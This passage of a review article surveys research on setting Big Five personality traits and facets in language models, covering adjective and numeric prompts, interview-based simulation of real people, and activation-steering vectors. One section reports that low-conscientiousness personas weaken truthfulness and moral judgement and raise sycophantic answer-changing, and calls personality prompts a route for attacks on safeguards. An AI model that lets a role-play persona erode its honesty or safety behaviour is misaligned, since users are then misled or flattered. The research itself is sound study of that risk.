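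Setting all five domains at once reduced the movement in scores for every model. GPT-4o lost more than a quarter of it and GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 60%. Extraversion retained the most movement. In GPT-4o, it still moved by 3.34 points, while the other domains moved by 2.20 to 2.44. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that extraversion is the trait people understand and write about most. The mix of traits may also matter, since 30 of the 32 profiles combine desirable traits with undesirable ones. If a model's answers reflect one overall impression of a character, good or bad, these profiles would get middling scores.

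Four of the models wrote social media posts as the characters from the first experiment. The correlation between the prompted level and the software ratings of these posts, averaged over the domains, was 0.68 for Flan-PaLM 540B, 0.78 for Llama 2-Chat 70B, 0.81 for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and 0.82 for GPT-4o. The lowest correlation for a single domain was 0.47, for openness in Flan-PaLM 540B.

The posts show how crude the extremes are. One of Flan-PaLM 540B's extremely disagreeable characters mostly repeats that it hates people. Its characters with extremely low openness hold conservative political views, which the paper attributes to possible bias in the training data. The prompt's adjectives for low openness include "extremely unintelligent" and "extremely socially conservative", and the second is a simpler explanation for those views.

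The adjectives describe facets, but these experiments set levels only for whole domains. Every adjective for a domain gets the same level, so no prompt combines high Friendliness with low Gregariousness. The reported scores are also all domain scores. The 300 answers could be turned into thirty facet scores, but these would only show which facets shift most readily with their domain. The experiments are strong evidence that capable models can follow five domain settings, at least on a questionnaire, but they don't test whether models can follow thirty separate facet settings.

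### Thirty descriptions with five numbers

In *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts*, Gunhee Cho and Yun-Gyung Cheong test the numerical format, which they call Big5-Scaler. Their short prompt describes each domain in general terms, a longer version describes the domain's six facets instead, and a third includes both descriptions. All three versions give only one number per domain.

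They varied one domain from 0 to 90 in steps of ten, kept the others at 50, and gave each character the IPIP-NEO-120. For Mistral-25B and Phi4-14B, the assigned number and the test score correlated above 0.8 in every domain with every prompt. LLaMA3-8B's results were erratic. With the short prompt, its openness score correlated at −0.24 with the assigned number, and facet descriptions raised this to 0.89. But the same change reduced the correlation for conscientiousness from 0.74 to 0.03. Each correlation is based on only about ten characters, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

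In a larger comparison, each combination of model, prompt and number scale had 50 characters with random scores in all five domains. The short prompt came closest to the targets for Mistral-25B and Phi4-14B, and a scale up to 10 usually worked better than scales up to 25, 50 or 100. Cho and Cheong conclude that models perform poorly with long, detailed descriptions. But the extra text only explained what extraversion includes, which the models had probably already learned. It added no information about the character, so the experiment doesn't show that facet targets are too much detail.

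Extreme settings were less successful. When the short prompt asked the older Alpaca-7B for the maximum on one domain at a time, it scored 4.03 to 4.37 on four domains but only 2.73 on neuroticism. It had scored 3.01 on neuroticism with no personality prompt. Cho and Cheong attribute this to safety training, which discourages models from expressing distress. That seems doubtful as a general explanation, since adjective prompts raised GPT-4o's neuroticism to 4.60.

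The characters were also hard to recognise in conversation. Two characters with random scores talked for twenty turns, and a judge model decided which was higher on a trait or whether they were similar. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The three judges, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-Chat, were right 35% to 41% of the time for LLaMA3-8B, 39% to 43% for Phi4-14B and 46% to 47% for Mistral-25B. Some pairs had similar scores and were bound to be difficult, but this is still a weak result for prompts that produced nearly perfect correlations on questionnaires.

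Imitating people worked even worse. For 17 graduate students, the typical error was about 1.8, compared with about 2.0 for random scores. The paper doesn't state the scale of these errors. If they are on the inventory's 1-to-5 scale, a model that answered 3 to everything would probably have done better.

### Low settings that fail item by item

*Evaluating LLM Alignment under Big Five Personality Prompting* (Kao and Volkova, 2026) used an even shorter prompt, such as "You have Low Agreeableness." Six models then completed a 50-item IPIP inventory 100 times for each setting. The first two columns average the five domains.

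| Model | High settings | Low settings | Low agreeableness | Low openness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o Mini | 4.93 | 1.31 | 1.21 | 2.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 4.98 | 1.50 | 2.14 | 1.72 |
| Gemma 2 | 4.93 | 1.54 | 1.33 | 2.27 |
| Llama 3.2 | 4.39 | 2.02 | 1.83 | 2.53 |
| Mistral NeMo | 4.76 | 2.07 | 2.16 | 2.98 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.42 | 2.97 | 3.39 | 3.83 |

All six models could act out high levels of a trait, but several had trouble with low levels. Claude 3 Haiku was still fairly agreeable and clearly open when told to be low in those traits.

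Particular items account for many of the failures. When a trait was set low, Kao and Volkova counted an answer as wrong if it scored 3 or higher. With agreeableness set low, answers to "Insult people" were wrong in 77% of runs for Mistral NeMo, 95% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 99% for Claude 3 Haiku and 100% for Gemma 2. Gemma 2's overall score for low agreeableness was still 1.33, close to the ideal of 1. Nine perfect answers and one refusal to be insulting, scored at 4.3, would give that average.

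When the prompt called for low openness, the items that matched it worst were about ability. GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite still described themselves as quick to understand things, and Mistral NeMo and Claude 3 Haiku still described themselves as having a rich vocabulary.

Some of these answers are reasonable. A person can be low in agreeableness because he is suspicious and boastful without insulting anyone, and someone who dislikes art and novelty may still think quickly. The prompt names only the domain, which leaves open which facets to lower, and the model may well skip those whose low end sounds rude or stupid. Naming the facets would specify which ones to lower. In a separate study described below, GPT-4.1 scored between 1.0 and 1.2 in all five domains when the prompts included the full list of low adjectives. GPT-4.1 is also a stronger model than these six, so it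 isn't clear how much the adjectives contributed to the low scores.

### How much detail is too much

A detailed prompt leaves less for the model to guess, but the details may weaken each other's effect. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* by building personas in stages. The simplest had only an age and a gender. Later versions added education, then a decision-making style, then a background.

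Each persona answered the same questions about tastes and attitudes. For each persona, the researchers averaged the model's final-layer activations (the numbers it computes just before choosing each word) over the answers. They treated each persona's average as a point and measured the average distance between the points.

| Model | Age and gender only | All five attributes | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
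| Qwen3-8B-Base | 4.10 | 3.17 | −23% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.81 | 3.60 | −54% |
| Qwen-72B-Base | 9.13 | 5.97 | −35% |
| Qwen-72B-Vision-Instruct | 14.38 | 5.90 | −59% |
| LLaMA-3.2-90B-Vision-Base | 8.23 | 5.82 | −29% |
| LLaMA-3.2-90B-Vision-Instruct | 14.19 | 6.43 | −55% |

Adding more information unexpectedly moved the personas closer together in every model, most of all in the instruction-tuned ones. In Qwen-72B-Vision-Instruct, adding education alone cut the distance between them to 7.55.

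Length doesn't seem to be the main cause. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues kept the attributes fixed and lengthened the description from 15 tokens to 2,050, the distance in Qwen-72B-Vision-Instruct rose from 14.57 to 15.39. Paraphrasing made little difference either. They conclude that the attributes interfere with each other.

How easy the personas are to tell apart depends on both the distance between them and how much each persona's answers vary when the model repeats them. The distances leave out this variation, so if it shrank too, the detailed personas could be just as distinct. But the researchers also found problems in behaviour. When models predicted which marketing emails would get many clicks, they were right 70% of the time with personas that had only an age and gender, and 59% with detailed customer profiles. The two sets of personas differed in content as well as detail, so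 this supports the main result only loosely.

The study didn't test facet profiles, and they could behave differently. A facet score directly specifies how a character should answer certain questions, while a model has to guess what a university degree implies about someone's taste in websites. But the adjective experiments show a similar dilution with personality traits. GPT-4o moved a domain by 3.54 points when the prompt set only that domain, and by 2.52 when it also set the other four. Setting thirty facets in one prompt could easily weaken the effect of each one further.

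A direct test would describe each of a few hundred real people in three prompts, using five domain scores, fifteen facet scores or all thirty facet scores. Extra wording about the domains would keep the prompts equally long. The researcher would measure the slopes for domains and for differences between sibling facets, both on a questionnaire and in ordinary replies, and run each character several times to see how much its answers vary. Thirty scores are worth including if they make the differences between sibling facets match the person's profile more closely without reducing the domain slopes.

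A shorter format may capture most of the benefit. The prompt could give the five domain levels and only the exceptions, for example "about average in extraversion, but takes charge and avoids crowds". If facets in the same domain correlate at 0.4, a typical person has about five facets that lie more than one standard deviation from their domain average, so the prompt would need about ten statements instead of thirty. Nobody appears to have tested this either. Other researchers use whole interview transcripts as prompts, or combine a short prompt with a steering vector.

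### Effects on ability and safety

A personality prompt also changes how a model performs on tests of capability and safety. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) gave the same adjectives to GPT-4.1, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. They set each domain to low, medium or high, and again scored only domains. They then ran benchmarks of general knowledge (MMLU), resistance to common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), moral judgement (ETHICS), knowledge useful for attacks (WMDP) and sycophancy.

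Fitz and colleagues report that low conscientiousness lowered scores the most, by 20 to 40 percentage points on safety tasks. When they compared high and low conscientiousness across reworded prompts and repeated runs, most of the gaps were smaller.

| Benchmark | High conscientiousness | Low conscientiousness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA, correct | 79.9% | 66.5% |
| ETHICS, everyday moral judgement, correct | 69.2% | 54.9% |
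| MMLU, correct | 86.2% | 82.2% |
| WMDP, chemistry, correct | 73.6% | 68.2% |
| Changed the answer when challenged | 29.3% | 76.1% |

The size of the MMLU gap is uncertain because the paper gives it as 4 points in one place and almost 15 in another. The drop on WMDP is not bad for safety, since that test measures dangerous knowledge.

Other traits had smaller effects. High extraversion lowered TruthfulQA scores by 4.6 points in GPT-4.1 and 6.8 in Llama-4-Maverick, and high neuroticism lowered Llama-3-70B-Instruct's score on everyday moral judgement by 10.5 points. Combining low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism lowered GPT-4.1's score on the same moral test by 26.4 points, but its MMLU score by less than 3. Setting every trait to medium raised GPT-4.1's TruthfulQA score by 3.9 points.

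Fitz and colleagues see personality as a new route for attacks on a model's safeguards. The benchmark results are a warning to anyone who deploys a character with low conscientiousness. But the prompt describes someone "extremely negligent" and "extremely careless", and a model that plays this part well should make mistakes, so the wrong answers probably come from the role rather than from lost ability.

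Facet targets could help here. A game designer who wants a messy character doesn't usually want one who gets facts wrong. Lowering only Orderliness might make the character messy without making it less accurate, but this would need testing because the study always used all the adjectives for a domain together.

The questionnaire scores from the same study also show how one setting affects other domains. These are GPT-4.1's scores, calculated from the reported changes.

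| Prompt | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No personality prompt | 3.95 | 4.05 | 3.45 | 4.13 | 2.47 |
| Medium conscientiousness | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Low conscientiousness | 3.38 | 1.10 | 2.97 | 2.85 | 3.85 |
| Low agreeableness | 2.53 | 2.68 | 2.87 | 1.00 | 2.47 |

Compared with no prompt, the low-conscientiousness prompt seems to lower GPT-4.1's agreeableness by 1.28 points. But the medium prompt lowers it by almost as much, 1.13 points, although it mentions only conscientiousness and asks for nothing extreme. Once GPT-4.1 has any character to play, it apparently stops answering as a friendly assistant and puts every unmentioned trait near the middle. Compared with the medium prompt, the low prompt lowers agreeableness by only 0.15 points but raises neuroticism by 0.85. A developer who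 wants a messy but kind character should therefore include kindness in the prompt, since the model may lose its usual kindness when it plays a role.

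## Matching the facet profiles of real people

An invented character has only the traits that someone wrote for it, but a model playing a real person can be checked against that person's answers to questions the prompt doesn't mention. Researchers have tested models on individuals and on whole samples, partly because simulated respondents could be a cheap way to first try out new questionnaires. The most detailed role-play study below covers fifteen facets, and the others report only domains or broader scales.

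### Copying scores and predicting answers

Suppose a prompt says that Maria scored 4.5 on Assertiveness, and the model, answering as Maria, agrees that she takes charge. This shows that the model can turn a score back into answers, which adjective prompts also show, but the researcher learns nothing new about Maria. To test simulation, the researcher has to compare the model's answers with answers that Maria gave elsewhere and that were left out of the prompt.

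In *Evaluating the ability of large language models to emulate personality*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 play real people from their Big Five profiles. The emulated scores agreed very closely with the people's own scores, but mostly because GPT-4 was copying the profiles it had been given. Its answers were also more internally consistent than those of the people it played, and they formed more distinct factors. Both properties are desirable in a questionnaire, but here they make the emulation less accurate.

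The results on external criteria are more informative. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues added demographic details to the profiles, the emulated scores predicted these criteria better. However, GPT-4's role-playing became less robust as the roles grew more complex.

### A 34-minute interview

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview*, prompted models with people's interview transcripts rather than their questionnaire answers. Their Personality Structured Interview has 32 questions about childhood, school, work, friendships and fears, such as "what kind of student were you in school?" The 357 participants, who were students and working adults, answered it online in about 34 minutes on average and also completed the BFI-2. Seven models then read each transcript and answered the 60 BFI-2 items as that person, at a temperature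 of 0.

The models' average correlations with the self-reports ranged from 0.43 to 0.52. The table shows three of the models and two comparisons.

| Source of the scores | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
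| Llama-3-70B | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o with a two-hour life interview | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Doctoral students reading transcripts | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

The life-interview figures come from Park and colleagues' 2024 *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. Wang, Zou and colleagues conclude that their interview gets comparable results in about a quarter of the time. This seems fair, but the two projects interviewed different people, and the shorter interview's lead comes entirely from extraversion. The averages over the other four domains are practically equal.

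An even shorter interview might work, because leaving out any one question generally changed the share of variance explained by no more than about 0.01. Nobody has tested dropping many questions at once.

GPT-4o's average error was 0.53 points for agreeableness and 0.80 for openness. Giving everyone the average score would produce an average error of about 0.8 standard deviations if scores are normally distributed. In a separate sample of 1,559 people who took the BFI-2, that would be 0.55 points for agreeableness and 0.61 for openness. So although GPT-4o ranked people moderately well on both traits, it did little better than this baseline on agreeableness and probably worse on openness.

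### How well people do

For the human comparison in the table, three doctoral students read the transcripts during an earlier trial of the interview and rated each person on a 15-item form. Their averaged ratings correlated at 0.36 with the self-reports. A meta-analysis that Wang, Zou and colleagues cite found the same average agreement between self-ratings and other people's ratings.

All seven models averaged higher than this. Part of their advantage comes from a longer questionnaire, which is less noisy. Correcting for unreliability on both sides raises the students' figure to about 0.46 and GPT-4o's to about 0.56, so a gap remains.

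A correlation of 0.36 is a useful benchmark, but a model could exceed it. The questionnaire and much of the interview record how people see themselves, so a model can reproduce this self-image without judging character better than a friend who disagrees with it.

The ceiling on a model's correlation with people's scores depends on retest reliability, the correlation between people's scores on two occasions. If that correlation is ρ, a model that had each person's stable level exactly right would correlate at √ρ with their answers from one occasion, because only the answers contain noise. With a retest correlation of 0.80, the ceiling would be about 0.89.

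Wang, Zou and colleagues report alphas but no retest correlations. In the sample of 1,559, facet alphas ranged from 0.67 for Compassion to 0.89 for Emotional Volatility. If retest correlations were similar to these alphas, the ceilings would lie between 0.82 and 0.94. The models' values of 0.43 to 0.52 are far below that.

Models agree much more closely with people about celebrities. *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures’ personalities* (Cao and Kosinski, 2024) compared GPT-4's ratings of 226 public figures with the pooled ratings of 600 people and found correlations of 0.76 to 0.87 on a ten-item inventory. Pooling removes much of the disagreement between raters, and GPT-4's training data probably included text about these figures. The result concerns public reputation at the domain level and doesn't transfer to private individuals' views of themselves.

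### Fifteen facets in the simulated sample

The correlations for individuals cover only the five domains. At the facet level, Wang, Zou and colleagues compared the simulated sample as a whole with the 1,559 people. This comparison tests whether the simulated facets vary and correlate realistically, but not whether each person's simulated facets match their real ones. The data include every BFI-2 answer, so other researchers could calculate the missing facet correlations.

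The table gives the results for GPT-4o with the interviews. Spread is the average standard deviation of a domain's three facets, and the last two columns give the average correlation between sibling facets.

| Domain | Mean, people | Mean, GPT-4o | Facet spread, people | Facet spread, GPT-4o | Sibling correlation, people | Sibling correlation, GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | 3.97 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
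| Conscientiousness | 3.89 | 3.47 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Extraversion | 2.99 | 2.72 | 1.05 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Agreeableness | 3.87 | 3.89 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Neuroticism | 2.70 | 3.04 | 1.12 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The averages are roughly right except for openness. The interviewees were about nine years younger than the comparison sample. This may explain some of the differences, but it can hardly explain a gap of 0.96 points on Intellectual Curiosity. Fourteen of the fifteen facets vary less than they do in people. Assertiveness is the worst case, with a standard deviation of 0.57 instead of 1.04.

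Thirteen of the fifteen sibling pairs are also too closely related. For example, Assertiveness and Energy Level correlate at 0.47 in people and 0.74 in the simulation. These correlations come from a factor analysis that separates the facets from random error, so less noisy answers can't explain the difference.

Sibling facets correlated even more strongly with the other prompts that Wang, Zou and colleagues tried with GPT-4o. The average sibling correlation was 0.71 in people, 0.81 with interviews, 0.83 with five-sentence personas and 0.91 with adjectives. The adjective prompts were at a disadvantage because each one listed five adjectives from a single domain, all at the same level.

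Confirmatory factor analysis gave more favourable results. Within domains, the three-facet structure fitted GPT-4o's answers as well as it fitted people's, with an average CFI of 0.90 for both. In the earlier study by Sühr's team, adding facets had worsened the fit for both GPT models. Given the GPT-4o result, that failure was probably not a general property of language models.

The loadings also match, with congruence coefficients of at least 0.98 for every facet, but this is a very lenient test because each facet has only four items. For Compassion, four equal loadings would have a congruence of 0.97 with people's loadings.

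The structure across domains fitted less well, with a CFI of 0.78 in the simulation against 0.85 in people. Neuroticism and openness correlated at −0.11 in people but at 0.30 in the simulation, so GPT-4o's more open characters tended to be more neurotic.

The simulation's correlations between personality and behaviour were also too strong. Wang, Zou and colleagues asked how often people did helpful things at work, such as coaching a colleague, and harmful things, such as insulting one. Conscientiousness correlated with helpful behaviour at 0.12 in people and 0.45 in the simulation. Agreeableness correlated with harmful behaviour at −0.30 in people and −0.54 in the simulation.

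### Why facets suffer more than domains

Narrow spread and high sibling correlations partly cancel out in a domain score, but both shrink the differences between facets. If *k* facets each have a standard deviation of *s* and correlate at *r*, then

spread of the domain average = *s* √((1 + (*k* − 1) *r*) / *k*)

spread of the difference between two siblings = *s* √(2(1 − *r*))

A smaller *s* reduces both the spread of domain averages and the spread of differences between sibling facets. A larger *r* increases the spread of domain averages but reduces the spread of sibling differences. In GPT-4o's simulated sample, *s* is on average 79% of the human value, and *r* is 0.81, compared with 0.71 in humans. With these values, the formulas predict a domain spread of about 82% of the human value and a spread of sibling differences of about 65%. The actual domain spread was 83%.

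A researcher who looked only at domains would therefore see a mild loss of variety, even though people who are assertive but not sociable, or kind but distrustful, would have become much rarer. Thirty facets allow many more such combinations than fifteen, so more of a person's profile depends on these differences.

### Predicting other questionnaires

In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave models 816 Chinese participants' answers to 20 Big Five items and had the models predict the same people's answers to nine other questionnaires, on subjects such as stress, anxiety, resilience and self-compassion. The study did not include Big Five facets.

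The main measure was the pattern of correlations between scales. Gemini 2.5 Flash reproduced the human pattern closely (*R*² = 0.92) but exaggerated it. The slope was 1.42, so a human correlation of 0.30 would come out at about 0.43. Every language model tested had a slope above 1. The slope hardly changed when Liu and colleagues shuffled the Big Five items or asked for one answer at a time.

Liu and colleagues argue, with reasonable evidence, that the models filter out the noise in human answers. Average alpha was 0.87 for the models and 0.75 for people, and adding noise to one model's predictions lowered its slope from 1.55 to 1.12. The 309 people left after excluding those who answered quickly also had slightly stronger correlations than the full sample.

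But noise probably explains less than half of the exaggeration. The standard correction predicts that raising alpha from 0.75 to 0.87 on both scales should strengthen their correlation by a factor of 0.87 / 0.75 = 1.16, which leaves a slope of about 1.22 unexplained. The sibling correlations from the interview study also suggest that noise is only part of the cause, since they remained too high after random error was removed. The models apparently also exaggerate how closely the traits themselves are related.

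The analysis of the models' written reasoning is more worrying for facets. Liu and colleagues used other models to judge how much each Big Five item had influenced a prediction, and compared the results with a regression trained on the human data. The importance ratings correlated with the regression's at 0.98 for domains but only 0.21 for individual items. The models picked the right domain and then treated its items as nearly interchangeable. Part of this mismatch may be noise, because a regression can't weigh closely related items precisely, and written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer. Still, we would expect this error from a model that reduces a person to five traits.

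The reasoning also contained short summaries of each person, such as "sensitive, prone to worry, imaginative". Predictions were best when the prompt included both the summary and the 20 answers, and worst with the summary alone. Researchers should therefore use a description alongside the scores rather than in place of them.

*Do participant-matched LLM personas approximate human survey data?* (Stojanov, 2026) covered a wider range of traits and attitudes. Stojanov matched GPT-4o personas to 177 people who had completed measures of 91 psychological constructs. One set of personas had only demographic details, and the other also had Big Five scores.

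Adding the Big Five scores brought the spread of scores much closer to that of real people but only slightly improved the match with each individual. GPT-4o reproduced some of the average patterns but only modestly reproduced differences between people. Errors for individuals fell mainly when Stojanov averaged several generated personas for the same person.

### One best guess or a realistic sample

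It is not always a mistake for a model's predictions to vary less than people's real scores. If the predictions correlate at *r* with the real scores, those with the smallest squared error have a standard deviation *r* times that of the real scores. GPT-4o's average correlation in the interview study was 0.51, so its best predictions would vary about half as much as people do. For the same reason, a weather forecaster who knows little about next month should predict temperatures near the average.

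A simulated sample, unlike a set of best guesses, needs the full human spread. Researchers can restore it by adding random variation with variance *s*²(1 − *r*²) to the best guesses. This makes the sample more realistic but each individual prediction less accurate. GPT-4o's domain scores had 83% of the human spread, which is too much for the best individual guesses and too little for a realistic sample.

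The added variation also has to match how facets vary relative to one another in people. If it moves all the facets of a domain together, the domain scores will look human, but the differences between sibling facets will stay too small. Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026), in *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?*, likewise argue that plausible scores are not enough and that simulated answers must also reproduce the variability and the links between traits found in people.

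### Conditioning a model on trait scores

Milano and Marocco designed their method to produce realistic samples. They feed a person's five domain scores into a frozen model through small trained components, rather than describing the person in words. One component converts the scores into eight vectors placed before the question, and others adjust the model's later layers. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, these components are about 0.4% of the model's size. Milano and Marocco trained them on 15,775 people's answers to 30 IPIP items and tested them on 20 other items.

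The match with the human factors was nearly perfect (0.99) on training items and about 0.85 on new items. The sizes of the correlations between domains differed from those in the human data three to four times as much as they differed between two halves of the human sample.

The scores given to the model aren't fully independent of the test either, because Milano and Marocco calculated them from all 50 items. They therefore rely more on four questionnaires that weren't used in training. The table compares results on two of these with published results for people.

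| Correlation with | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grit, people | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.24 | −0.40 |
| Grit, simulated | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.38 | −0.36 |
| Procrastination, people | 0.03 | −0.62 | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.24 |
| Procrastination, simulated | −0.38 | −0.52 | −0.36 | −0.38 | 0.56 |

The simulated links between procrastination and personality have the right sign wherever the link in people is clear, but simulated procrastinators score worse on every desirable trait. In people, procrastination mainly goes with low conscientiousness, whereas the simulated procrastinators are also closed-minded, withdrawn, unkind and, above all, neurotic.

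Milano and Marocco checked for this by comparing the model with a simple rule that good outcomes go with high scores on four domains and low neuroticism. Across the four questionnaires, the model's profiles had an average correlation of 0.87 with the published ones, compared with 0.82 for the rule's. The model's advantage was clearest on grit and procrastination. In a regression that separated the five traits, the expected trait stood out for grit and for leadership, so the model learned more than this rule, but only somewhat more.

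### A test with thirty facets

The same design could use thirty facet scores instead of five domain scores. It would need many people's answers to a thirty-facet inventory, such as the 307,313 sets of answers to the IPIP-NEO-300 mentioned earlier. To avoid copying, the researcher should calculate each person's facet scores from half of the items and test the model on the other half.

To match an individual's facet profile, the best starting point is an interview with someone who has also completed a thirty-facet inventory. The closest evidence is the life-story study by Arumugam's team, which involved no role-play. Its average AUC of about 0.64 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.3, if high and low scorers were split at the median and scores are normally distributed.

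The most important result would be the correlation between predicted and real differences between sibling facets. A model that has only a person's domain scores right would get about zero. The ceiling is also lower than for a single facet, because subtracting two related scores removes much of what they share and keeps the noise of both. If both facets have the same alpha and their observed correlation is *r*, the reliability of the difference is

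(α − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

With an alpha of 0.75 and a correlation of 0.40, this is 0.58, so even a perfect model could reach only 0.76. Ten-item scales with an alpha of 0.88 would raise the limit to about 0.88. The longer inventory is worth the extra time because each person has to complete it only once, and the model can answer it as often as needed.

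## Steering facets through internal activations

A prompt describes a character in words, and the model has to infer the character's behavior from that description. Researchers who have a model's weights can instead change its activations, the numbers it computes while generating text. This takes no room in the prompt and doesn't require retraining, but outsiders can't do it with models that a company offers only through its own servers.

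One team has used this method to build a separate control for each of the thirty facets, but it checked the results only by domain. Experiments on the five domains suggest that facets of the same domain may be hard to steer separately.

### Adding a vector

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, usually several thousand, called activations. Each layer computes an output from this list and adds it to the list. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

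To find a direction for a trait, researchers run the model on texts that show a high level of it and texts that show a low level, then subtract the average activations:

*v* = mean(high) − mean(low)

This is the difference-of-means vector. A program then steers the model by adding the vector to the residual stream at one or more layers:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Here *h* is the current list of activations and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes towards the low end of the trait.

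Suppose a model had only three activations per token, averaging (2.0, 0.5, 1.0) for assertive texts and (0.5, 0.5, 3.0) for unassertive ones. The difference is (1.5, 0, −2.0), and dividing it by its length, 2.5, gives *v* = (0.6, 0, −0.8). If the current activations are (1.0, 2.0, 1.5) and α is 2, adding α*v* changes them to (2.2, 2.0, −0.1). Their position along *v*, calculated by multiplying each activation by the matching number in *v* and adding the results, rises by 2, from −0.6 to 1.4.

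*The Steerable Self* compared several ways of steering the Big Five in small Llama models. Adding a vector was the most consistent in both directions and raised judge models' scores by about 25% at the best layer.

A difference of means includes everything that differs between the two sets of texts. If the assertive texts are also more cheerful, the vector will contain some cheerfulness. A sparse autoencoder is one way of cleaning this up. It is a small network that converts the activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given token, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. Training minimises

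‖*z* − *ẑ*‖² + λ Σ|*f*|

where *z* is the original activations, *ẑ* is the reconstruction and *f* is the list of features. The first term rewards accuracy and the second penalises the use of many features at once. Many of the resulting features correspond to one recognisable idea, and each has its own direction that a program can add to the residual stream.

### Thirty vectors from 15,000 sentences

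Tang, Wan and colleagues combined these tools in February 2026 in *Facet-Level Persona Control by Trait-Activated Routing*. They first listed typical high and low behaviours for each facet and matched them to everyday situations, such as group work or receiving feedback. A GPT-5-class model then wrote short first-person sentences showing the high end of each facet, and changed each one as little as possible to make it show the low end. An invented pair for Assertiveness would be "When my group can't decide, I choose" and "When my group can't decide, I wait". Each facet has 250 high and 250 low sentences, for a total of 15,000.

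The pairing is a good idea, because both sentences share a situation and the subtraction largely cancels it out.

Tang and colleagues checked the sentences in three ways. A second model screened all of them, and ten psychology graduate students judged a sample of 50 per facet. They rewrote the sentences that either check had flagged, then trained a classifier to predict the facet of new sentences. Its macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives every facet equal weight, was 78.4%, compared with about 3% for guessing. Only 6.2% of its errors put a sentence in the wrong domain.

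They reasonably take this as a sign that little leaks between domains, but it also means that about 94% of the errors confused facets in the same domain, compared with 17% if the errors had been random. The classifier's task may also have been easier than it seems, because the high and low sentences for a facet have the same label and the same situations. It could often recognise Gregariousness from the mention of a party, without detecting whether the speaker likes parties.

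### Training and choosing the vectors

The next step was to turn the sentences into vectors. Tang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on ordinary text for a middle layer of two models, Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B. For each facet they kept the features that best separated high from low sentences and used the difference of means on those features as a starting vector. They then adjusted it to minimise

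total loss = contrast + β × distance + λ‖*v*‖²

The contrast term takes a low sentence, adds the vector to its features and measures the cosine similarity of the result with the average high sentence (*c*₊) and the average low sentence (*c*₋). Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The term is

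contrast = −log [exp(*s c*₊) / (exp(*s c*₊) + exp(*s c*₋))]

where *s* is a fixed scale. It is small when the steered sentence looks much more like a high sentence than a low one. Before computing it, the researchers handicap the vector by lowering *c*₊ and raising *c*₋ by set margins. With *s* = 10, cosines of 0.80 and 0.50 would give a loss of only 0.05, so training would have little left to do. If the margins change them to 0.66 and 0.60, the loss is about 0.4 and training keeps pushing.

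The distance term is the steered sentence's distance from the high average minus its distance from the low average, and the last term keeps the vector short. The contrast term was essential. In a test on extraversion, vectors trained without it moved sentences away from both averages and worked worse than untrained vectors.

The formula for Tang and colleagues' objective compares only the high and low ends of one facet. They say the objective also separates facets from each other, but nothing in the formula pushes the vector for Assertiveness away from the vector for Friendliness.

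Adding thirty vectors at once could make them interfere with each other, so the system includes a router. Before answering, the role-playing model reads the user's question and picks the facets in each domain that the question is most likely to bring out. A program then adds only the vectors for those facets. The idea comes from trait activation theory, which holds that a trait shows only in situations that call for it. For example, a request for writing advice can bring out openness but not extraversion. The paper doesn't report results without the router, so the router's effect is unknown. A facet that the router overlooks gets no steering, even if the character is supposed to be extreme on it.

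### What the results measure

The models played 26 characters and answered 44 open-ended questions from the InCharacter benchmark, and GPT-4o scored the answers. In a second version, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o add a concrete situation to each question. A character counted as correct only if all five domains matched the reference. These are the numbers of correct characters, calculated from the reported percentages.

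| Method | Qwen3-4B, original questions | Qwen3-4B, with situations | Mistral-7B, original questions | Mistral-7B, with situations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Role-play without added steering | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Domain levels in the prompt | 13 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Difference-of-means vectors | 19 | 20 | 20 | 22 |
| Autoencoder vectors | 20 | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| Difference-of-means vectors and prompt | 21 | 21 | 10 | 12 |
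| Autoencoder vectors and prompt | 21 | 23 | 22 | 23 |

The vectors did much better than the prompt alone. The best result was 88.5% (23 of 26 characters), but with so few characters, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 98%.

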